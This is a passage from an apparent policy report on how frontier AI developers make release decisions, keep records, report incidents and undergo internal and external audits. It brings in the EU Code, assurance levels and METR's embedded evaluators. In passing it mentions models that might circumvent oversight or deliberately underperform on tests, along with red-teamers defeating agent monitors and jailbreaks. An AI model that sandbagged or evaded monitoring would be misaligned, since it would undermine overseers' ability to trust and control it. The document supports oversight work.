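Nobody knows how long that credit should last. Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning or clever prompting can bring back unlearned abilities, and they do not agree on how to make the removal permanent. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can repair a safeguard after it fails, but safeguards on published weights have to withstand fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet, and no test at release can show that they will. Developers could include these safeguards in their yearly retests of old models, so that hospitals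 and other likely targets know when the protection has failed.

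## Release decisions, records and incident reports

Once a developer has test results, a risk estimate and evidence about its safeguards, it has to decide whether to release the model. A standard can specify how the developer makes that decision, who takes part, what they record, and what the developer must do if the model later causes harm.

### Ways to reach a decision

The simplest way to decide on a release is to compare the test results with thresholds the developer set beforehand. If the model has crossed one, the developer checks whether the safeguards it promised at that level are in place. An auditor can easily repeat this check, but it gives no clear answer when the tests don't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its explanation of the February revision of its safety policy that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous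 than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.

A developer can also weigh the harm against the benefits. Suppose a model, even with its safeguards, would raise the number of successful ransomware attacks on hospitals from 0.1 to 0.15 a year. At $50 million per attack, the extra damage is $2.5 million a year. If hospitals can use the model to repair their own software and prevent 0.08 attacks a year, the benefit is $4 million and the release looks worthwhile. If they prevent only 0.04, the benefit is $2 million, which is less than the damage. The developer would prefer the higher figure. Hospitals that can't use the model would bear the harm without the benefit. Anthropic's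 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to explain in its periodic Risk Reports whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The EU Code's rule for going ahead refers only to whether the risks are acceptable, not to benefits.

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument about a particular deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. This is useful because a model can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A standard could require a short safety case, covering only containment and internal use, before a training run continues past a stated point.

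These methods can work together. A threshold can determine when the developer needs a full safety case, and the safety case can determine whether the model meets the risk limit. Weighing costs and benefits is then most useful for choosing among options that meet the limit.

### A safety case for a cyber claim

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. A hypothetical one for the hospital example might look like this:

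- **Claim:** For six months after release on the developer's own servers, the model will add successful ransomware attacks on regional hospitals at a rate of no more than 0.02 a year.
- **Argument:** Without safeguards, the model would add 0.1 attacks a year. At most 15% of that risk remains when criminals have to get past the safeguards. There is also at most a 2% chance that someone steals the weights, which would make the safeguards useless. The added risk is therefore at most 0.1 × (0.15 + 0.02) = 0.017 attacks a year.
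- **Evidence:** The 0.1 comes from capability tests and expert estimates. The 15% comes from outside testers with the same skills, money and time as the criminals, and the 2% from attempted thefts and a review of the security design.
- **Assumptions:** Monitoring covers every route to the model, nobody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, and the model gets no new tools.

Reviewers should spend more time on the safeguard tests than on the theft estimate, because the safeguard figure affects the total more. If 25% of the risk remained after safeguards, the total would be 0.027, above the limit. If the chance of theft doubled to 4% instead, the total would be 0.019, still below the limit. If a universal jailbreak circulated, the added risk could return to 0.1, five times the limit, so the developer should state beforehand how quickly it would restrict access.

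The Code has a similar requirement but doesn't use the term. A signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The people who write a safety case often want the release to go ahead, and may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The developer could have a second team write the best case against release and give both documents to whoever decides. It is harder to say how strong the argument for safety must be. Anthropic now bases its recommendations for the industry on strong arguments for safety instead of fixed safety levels, but acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. For now, a standard can require the parts of a safety case, but there is no agreed threshold for judging whether the whole case is strong enough.

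### Who decides and who checks

The text of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A signatory that assigns them as follows, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it meets this part of the Code:

| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk |
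| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | Carries out risk assessments and monitors the process |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Tells the board or other oversight body whether the process is adequate |

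The separation matters because a head of product usually benefits from an early release. However, the Code does not specify who makes the final decision. It only requires the company to describe how it made the decision.

Companies assign release decisions to different people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, normally decide. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint board members. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model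 reaches an alert threshold.

A board can do much less to prevent harm if it learns of a release only afterwards. A standard could require that the board committee receive the risk assessment, with any written objections, at least five business days before release, and have the power to delay the release.

### Setting up internal audit

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Developers already hire outsiders to test particular models, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone gives assurance about company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares options for scope, staffing, frequency and access. It draws mainly on auditing standards and published examples because there is little experience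 of internal audit at frontier developers.

Audits of the model itself examine whether capability tests and filters are reliable. They give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay useful for longer. For example, an auditor could check how many of 20 past alarms reached someone with the authority to stop the activity. Audits of governance are the cheapest, but they can miss technical failures when the paperwork is good. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, yet it left known security flaws unrepaired.

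Staff auditors know the company's systems and can work without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may not trust their findings. Engineers who become auditors may also have to check controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company other services. Gomez and colleagues find that the best balance is for the company to employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

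Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, so there could be three releases between yearly audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Automated log checks can run continuously, but someone has to verify that they work. A reasonable minimum would be a yearly audit of governance, a targeted review of the most important safeguards after each major release, and automated checks in between.

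An auditor's conclusions also depend on how much access the company gives. Policies and organisation charts describe how the company is supposed to work, but auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether it works that way. To check technical safeguards, they may need logs, test results or access to the model. Companies can limit the security risk by restricting what an auditor sees and for how long, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research inspect the internal reasoning of two models. If the company can't give enough access, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

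### What the developer must write down

The Code requires a framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model, though one report can cover several closely connected models.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Triggers for extra tests; acceptance criteria; safeguards planned for each risk tier; forecasts; responsibilities; any role for outsiders in decisions; how the company updates the framework | The model's design, uses and intended behaviour; the reasons for going ahead; risk estimates and test results; safeguards and their limits; outside evaluators' reports; development plans for the next six months |
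| First due | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before it goes on the market | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months after the model goes on the market | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see how the model behaved. An auditor should also draw some samples, in case the developer's selection was not random.

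A company may have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. A standard should require the developer to tell its auditor which document governs each decision and what happens if two conflict.

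The developer should also have to keep:

- each change to the risk register, with its date, its reason and the name of the person who made it;
- each departure from the framework, who approved it and why;
- objections from staff, the reply, and the date on which the decision-makers saw both.

The Code requires a signatory reviewing its framework to list the times it did not follow the framework, give the reasons, and plan remedies for any lapses that might recur. The Code treats open challenge as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but it does not list staff objections among the contents of the Model Report.

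Suppose the head of cyber testing objects to a release planned for 18 May because a second test team had four days instead of ten. The chief risk officer replies that the first team's result was far below the threshold, and the board committee reads both messages on 8 May. An auditor can check whether the first team's result was that low. Without a record of this exchange, the auditor might never learn that the company had cut the second test short.

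Staff may soften their objections if they expect outsiders to read them. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and gives its board quarterly updates on the reports. A standard could similarly let the developer remove staff names before showing objections to an auditor.

### Monitoring and new assessments

Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, checking public forums and known malware, and analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

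A signatory must update the Model Report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Examples include:

- one of the conditions that the developer said would invalidate its justification has occurred;
- the model has gained new abilities, tendencies or tools, or can use more computing power;
- people use the model differently or have built it into different products;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
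- better tests or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

If the developer plans such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. In the water company example, the developer could not have given the model internet access on 3 June and assessed the risk afterwards. For other changes, the Code requires only an update within a "reasonable amount of time". A standard could set a limit of 20 business days for most cases, matching the Code's usual testing period, and require temporary restrictions if the danger is more urgent.

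The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model hasn't changed, if it is about as safe as an earlier model, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month. Release dates often slip, so a standard should end this last exemption on the planned release date. Otherwise a developer could keep postponing both the new model and the update on the old one.

### Reporting a serious incident

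Under the Code, the deadline for the first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, depends on the harm:

- **two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- **ten days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

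The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer can't wait for proof, because a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. A hypothetical breach shows how the deadlines work:

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Criminals use the model to break into a hospital group's network and copy patient records |
| 1 March | The developer's monitoring flags a suspicious account |
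| 3 March | The developer compares its logs with the hospitals' and suspects that its model helped |
| 8 March | The initial report is due, with the dates, harm, chain of events, evidence of the model's role and the developer's response |
| 5 April and 3 May | Intermediate reports are due, because the incident remains unresolved |
| 20 May | The developer finishes repairing and retesting the safeguards, which resolves the incident |
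| 19 July | The final report is due, including the root cause and the safeguards that failed |

If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the initial report would have been due on 5 March. The developer must keep its records for at least five years, so it would have to keep a final report dated 19 July 2027 until at least 19 July 2032.

The deadline starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. Under a five-day limit starting then, its first report would have been due on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. A standard should require developers to record when the first alarm went off, when someone first suspected the model, and when management found out. An auditor could then see whether the company had been slow to investigate.

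### Late reports and rewritten commitments

A developer can undermine a careful process by changing its criteria after seeing the results, or by publishing its reasons only after release. Under the Code, a signatory can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the detailed test results, so customers could use the model for about three weeks before the AI Office saw them.

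Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and its system cards also describe new models. This schedule avoids repeating a long report for small changes, but the company decides which changes are significant. A standard should require developers to complete the safety case before every release, even if they publish a shorter version later.

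Companies can also rewrite their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. Besides its argument about less careful competitors, Anthropic justified the change by saying that ambiguous test results made it harder to persuade others to act, that governments had moved slowly on safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. It cited RAND's judgement that security against top-priority state operations was "currently not possible".

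These are serious reasons. Anthropic could instead have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it could always meet them, and it changed the policy before reaching those levels. Still, the company withdrew a promise when keeping it looked likely to become burdensome. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the promise protected outsiders less than many of them thought.

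Anthropic still promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained when two conditions hold: it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would lose the least by waiting under these conditions. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

A voluntary standard can't stop a company from changing its policy, but it can make it harder to change the policy to suit an imminent release. A clause might read: "The developer shall publish any weakening of a requirement at least 30 days before it takes effect, and shall not apply it to a model that it has already begun to test." Under its current policy, Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. With this clause, a developer that began testing a model on 1 June and announced a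 weaker rule on 15 June would have to judge that model by the old rule. It could use the new rule for models it began testing on or after 15 July, when customers, employees and regulators would have had a month to object.

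## Planning and carrying out a voluntary audit

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, when its promised minimum standards for internal controls are also due. An auditor hired on the last day would have a month before the review deadline, and might not see the finished standards until the end of that month. This allows time for a narrow check at most, so the company and the auditor need to agree first on the kind of check.

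### Four different checks

People use "audit" to mean at least four things. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and an outside team finds that the model completes 58.

- **Testing the model** produces the score of 58 and a description of how the team got it.
- **Checking the company against its own framework** shows that it complied, because 58 is below 60.
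- **Checking conformity with an outside standard** might show that it failed. If the standard requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be below the threshold, the model doesn't qualify, because the interval runs from about 48% to 67%.
- **Judging whether the risk is acceptable** depends on who could misuse the model and how much damage they would do. An auditor might accept the risk at 58 because only vetted hospitals can use the model, or reject it because the company set its threshold too high.

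The company could truthfully announce that an auditor had confirmed its compliance with its framework, and many readers would take this to mean that the model was safe. The contract and the published report should therefore state what the auditor checked. Whether the risk is acceptable is the hardest question to give an auditor, because there is no agreed limit to apply. An auditor can more easily judge whether the evidence supports the company's own claim about the risk.

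### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal so far. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that uses deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for training compute, and evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company.

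The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would leave out broad social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills, and concentrate on models whose weights are not public.

The object of the audit is the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

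- The auditor examines the main product, while an internal model has fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
- The company changes the configuration after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or adding a tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when an agent completes a harmful task in a series of harmless-looking steps.
- The public product is well protected, but the servers that store the weights are not.

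Auditors should therefore study the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which an audit of OpenAI's products alone could have missed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. In the table, black-box access means that auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them see everything.

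| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with the model's reasoning and the option to turn off some filters; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, interviews with key staff, and many company statements taken on trust | Can find glaring problems in one system, but not gaps between paperwork and practice |
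| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; staff in several departments | Repeats of some company tests; checks that the audited model is the deployed one; decision records | Can find negligence and selective reporting, if the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
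| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Continuous monitoring, and reviews of major decisions as they happen | Can find most concealment, but not deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

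They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice, and most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

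The levels are a useful shorthand, but each one combines access, duration and scope. An audit can be extensive in one of these respects and limited in another. For example, a team might spend a year inside a company without seeing how its models are built. A standard should require the auditor to report access, duration and scope separately, even if it also names a level.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

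Financial auditors have long offered two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, as in a review of half-year accounts, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't make sense, then report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, as in a full annual audit, they also test the company's controls and check samples of its records, and they give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and an audit can still miss fraud when several people forge records together.

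Suppose a developer claims that its biology filter ran on every product throughout 2026. For limited assurance, an auditor could interview the filter team and look for odd drops in the monthly number of alerts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor could pick random hours from each product's logs and confirm that the filter was on. The monthly totals might look normal even if the filter had never run on one product, but the auditor would find the gap in the logs. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

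AAL-1 takes its name from limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. AAL-2 is closer to reasonable assurance because auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. But financial auditors have accounting rules and a working idea of how large an error must be to matter, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of either. For now, an auditor can reasonably give a positive opinion on a narrow claim, such as "the company followed its release procedure for this model", but not on whether the company's overall risk is acceptable.

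### The steps of an engagement

1. **Agree on scope and criteria.** The contract names the models, departments, period and clauses that the audit covers, and the level of assurance. The auditor should be able to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up, because otherwise the company could confine the audit to its best-run teams.
2. **Secure access.** The auditor needs models, records and staff, and enough computing power to run tests. It should try out the accounts and tools before the audit period begins, and log every request the company refuses.
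3. **Collect evidence.** Written statements are the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the answers with raising METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. An auditor should compare at least some such answers with logs.
4. **Test samples.** The auditor chooses records or test results, checks them against the criteria, and repeats some of the company's own tests.
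5. **Hear the company's reply.** By a fixed date, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The auditor keeps the reply on file, and an arbitrator can settle disputes that would otherwise delay the report.
6. **Grade the findings.** Auditors of ISO management systems usually distinguish a major nonconformity, which casts doubt on whether the system works, from a minor one, which is an isolated lapse.
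7. **Report.** The report gives the scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasons and recommendations. The board receives the full version. The public can receive a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.
8. **Follow up.** The auditor checks whether the company has fixed the problems, since a promise to fix them is not evidence.

The company's reply needs particular care when the company can rewrite the document being audited. METR published two versions of a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report and recommended the original to readers, because it was based on the report as METR first received it. A standard could require auditors to keep the first version of the document they receive and to list the changes the company made after seeing their criticism. Readers could then tell whether the company had found a problem itself or learned of it from the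 auditor.

### Access and confidentiality

The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not specify what this means in practice, and that there is no common way to describe levels of access. One company could therefore offer two days with a finished product and another two months with its training logs, and both could call this appropriate.

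The claim being audited should determine what access the auditor gets. Black-box access is enough to check whether a model answers a set of dangerous questions. To check whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests, the auditor may need to examine its internals. If the claim is about how the company trained the model, the auditor may need to see the training logs.

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, especially if the auditor also works for their competitors. They can give auditors monitored laptops, let them read the most sensitive documents only on site, or show certain details to only part of the team. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Auditors can also run tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides the model from the auditor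 and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in production.

An auditor that holds several companies' secrets is a target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A standard should include security requirements for auditors as well as developers. It should also bar developers from keeping the auditor's private test questions or training on them.

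If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. A milder rule would be to mark the claim as unverified. This seems fairer when the company is legally required to withhold the information, such as customers' personal data.

### From "rigorous" to a clause an auditor can check

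A committee might begin with the clause "Evaluations shall be rigorous." Nobody would object to it, but an auditor could not show that a developer had broken it. The committee could instead write:

"For each evaluation it cites in a release decision, the developer shall record, before the first run, the risk the evaluation addresses, the setting to which the result applies, the model version, the number of attempts and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. Before the decision, a person who did not run the evaluation shall repeat at least 30 of its tasks, or all of them if there are fewer, and record any differences."

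The first two items follow advice for evaluators in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by a Canadian government department. To check the clause, an auditor would need:

- the release decisions, to see which evaluations the developer cited;
- the plans, from a system in which staff cannot change the dates;
- the run logs, which show when testing began and on which version;
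- the results of the repeated tasks, and the name of the person who repeated them.

Suppose the developer cited 48 evaluations in three release decisions. Eight produced scores within ten points of a threshold, and the auditor checks all of these because a small error could have changed the decision. The auditor also checks 12 of the other 40, chosen at random.

In one of the eight, a hacking test, the first run was on 9 March and the plan is dated 14 March. The model scored 63 on the first run, and the threshold in the plan is 65. Of the 12 random evaluations, two have no repeated tasks. The company replies that its engineers had agreed on 65 at a meeting on 6 March, but it has no notes of the meeting. The auditor might write:

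"The developer recorded the threshold for its March hacking test five days after the first run, when it already knew the score. This is a major nonconformity, and the developer should not cite the test as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Someone who has not seen the score should set the threshold again, and the team should repeat the test with new tasks. In two of 12 randomly chosen evaluations, nobody repeated any tasks before the decision, which is a minor nonconformity."

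With two failures in a random sample of 12, the number among all 40 evaluations could be anywhere from 2 to 17, at 95% confidence, so the auditor shouldn't claim that 17% of the remaining evaluations lack repeated tasks. A sample without failures would also be limited evidence that there are none, just as a model failing every attempt at a dangerous task is limited evidence that it can't do the task. If just one of the 40 evaluations broke the rule, a random sample of 12 would miss it 70% of the time.

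### When a clause is too precise or too loose

The rewritten clause covers dates, records and repetition, but not the quality of the test. A developer could conform by planning an easy test and repeating 30 easy tasks. More detailed requirements might make this worse. If the clause required 20 evaluations per model, a developer short of time would have a reason to run 20 quick evaluations instead of five thorough ones. Brundage and colleagues warn about this tendency to aim for the measure instead of its purpose, and suggest combining lasting goals with practices that can change as AI does.

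Precise wording works best for facts that an auditor can check in records, such as who approved a release and when. Judging the quality of a test takes expertise, so the standard could also set a goal, for example that an evaluation must be able to reveal a capability if the model has it, and require the auditor to explain its verdict in writing. Using both kinds of clause would partly offset the weaknesses of each.

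Standard-setters could test a draft clause by giving the same evidence to ten auditors. If five pass the company and five fail it, the clause is probably too vague. If all ten pass the company but specialists consider the tests worthless, the clause has auditors checking the wrong thing.

### Release dates and continuous audits

Outside reviews often arrive after the decision they might have influenced. Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August 2026, and METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days later. In the meantime, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

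A developer could shorten the delay to a model's release by having the auditor do most of the work before the model is finished. If an audit takes 30 working days, the auditor might spend 22 of them on governance, security and past decisions, and the other eight on the final model and its safeguards. A developer that releases the model before the auditor has finished should have to say so in the release documents.

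Yearly audits work less well for filters and tools, which a developer can change in an afternoon. If an auditor issues a yearly certificate on 15 January and the developer loosens a filter on 1 March, the certificate could mislead customers for more than ten months. As with internal audits, automated checks and post-release reviews can cover the time between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues also propose certificates that lapse when one of their stated conditions no longer holds.

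Continuous monitoring costs more, and the auditor still has to decide which changes matter. If every small update suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore the suspensions. There is no consensus yet on which changes should suspend it, but a standard could start with those that already call for retesting the safeguards, and also include new ways for customers to access the model.

### When the company prepares what the auditor sees

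A company that knows what an auditor will examine can make it look better beforehand. It might offer its best-documented model, coach staff for interviews or run extra filters during the audit. Some preparation is harmless or even useful, since it can lead the company to fix real faults, but it makes the auditor's sample unrepresentative of the company's normal practice.

The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing its own samples and naming them on the day of the audit. It should also compare the company's lists with records the company keeps for other purposes. For example, a data centre's logs might show that it performed 10^26 operations in a quarter, while the training runs and other uses on the company's list total 8.8 × 10^25. The unlisted 1.2 × 10^25 operations would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The cause may only be poor bookkeeping, but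 the auditor should ask for an explanation.

The auditor can check that it tested the same model that customers use by comparing statistical patterns in the tested model's answers with those in the customer version's answers. It can also interview staff without their managers present and give them a confidential way to report concerns. These measures make it harder for the company to stage what the auditor sees, but an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, and should state that assumption in its report.

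### What outside reviewers have seen and found

Outside access used to be rare. METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no special access for some time afterward, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other materials. METR agreed with the claim and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would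 help in some places.

The May 2026 review was more critical of Anthropic's argument, which was that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers used additional non-public materials from Anthropic and some non-public information from an earlier review. They found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been low, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi similarly summed up a later METR review as questioning the company's method but affirming that the risk was low.

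For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than it had in its earlier work. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

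Narrow engagements have also been productive. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people, one of them from Redwood Research, had similar success against OpenAI's monitoring in October. These were tests of safeguards, not audits of the companies, but they found faults that an auditor reading the monitoring policy would probably have missed.

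### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees now do this at Anthropic. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

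Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

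On paper, METR's access goes beyond AAL-1 and in some respects beyond AAL-2, but the team lacks the authority to examine everything that AAL-3 requires. Its small size also limits what it can do. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. A small team can still do good work on a few questions if it says which areas it did not examine.

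Other arrangements are less advanced. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture. It will pay Accenture directly and has other business with the firm, which raises questions about independence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported in October that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own.

For a separate investigation published on 5 November, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied between mid-August and late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It believed AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. Outsiders could not have made this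 estimate as well from public information because some of the evidence came from unreleased models.

The finding bears on Anthropic's framework, which has a threshold for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. That was her reading, not a formal audit finding. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

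Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the details from the public, but not from a second auditor bound by the same confidentiality rules. A standard could require the company to show such an auditor the full evidence whenever a main conclusion depends on redacted material, and to publish whether the second auditor agreed.

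## Choosing, qualifying and paying the auditor

The White House accord asks companies to bring in outside auditors, but it does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could both keep this commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance and might gain from strict entry rules, but the omission is still a problem for anyone who must rely on the reports.

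### What an auditor needs

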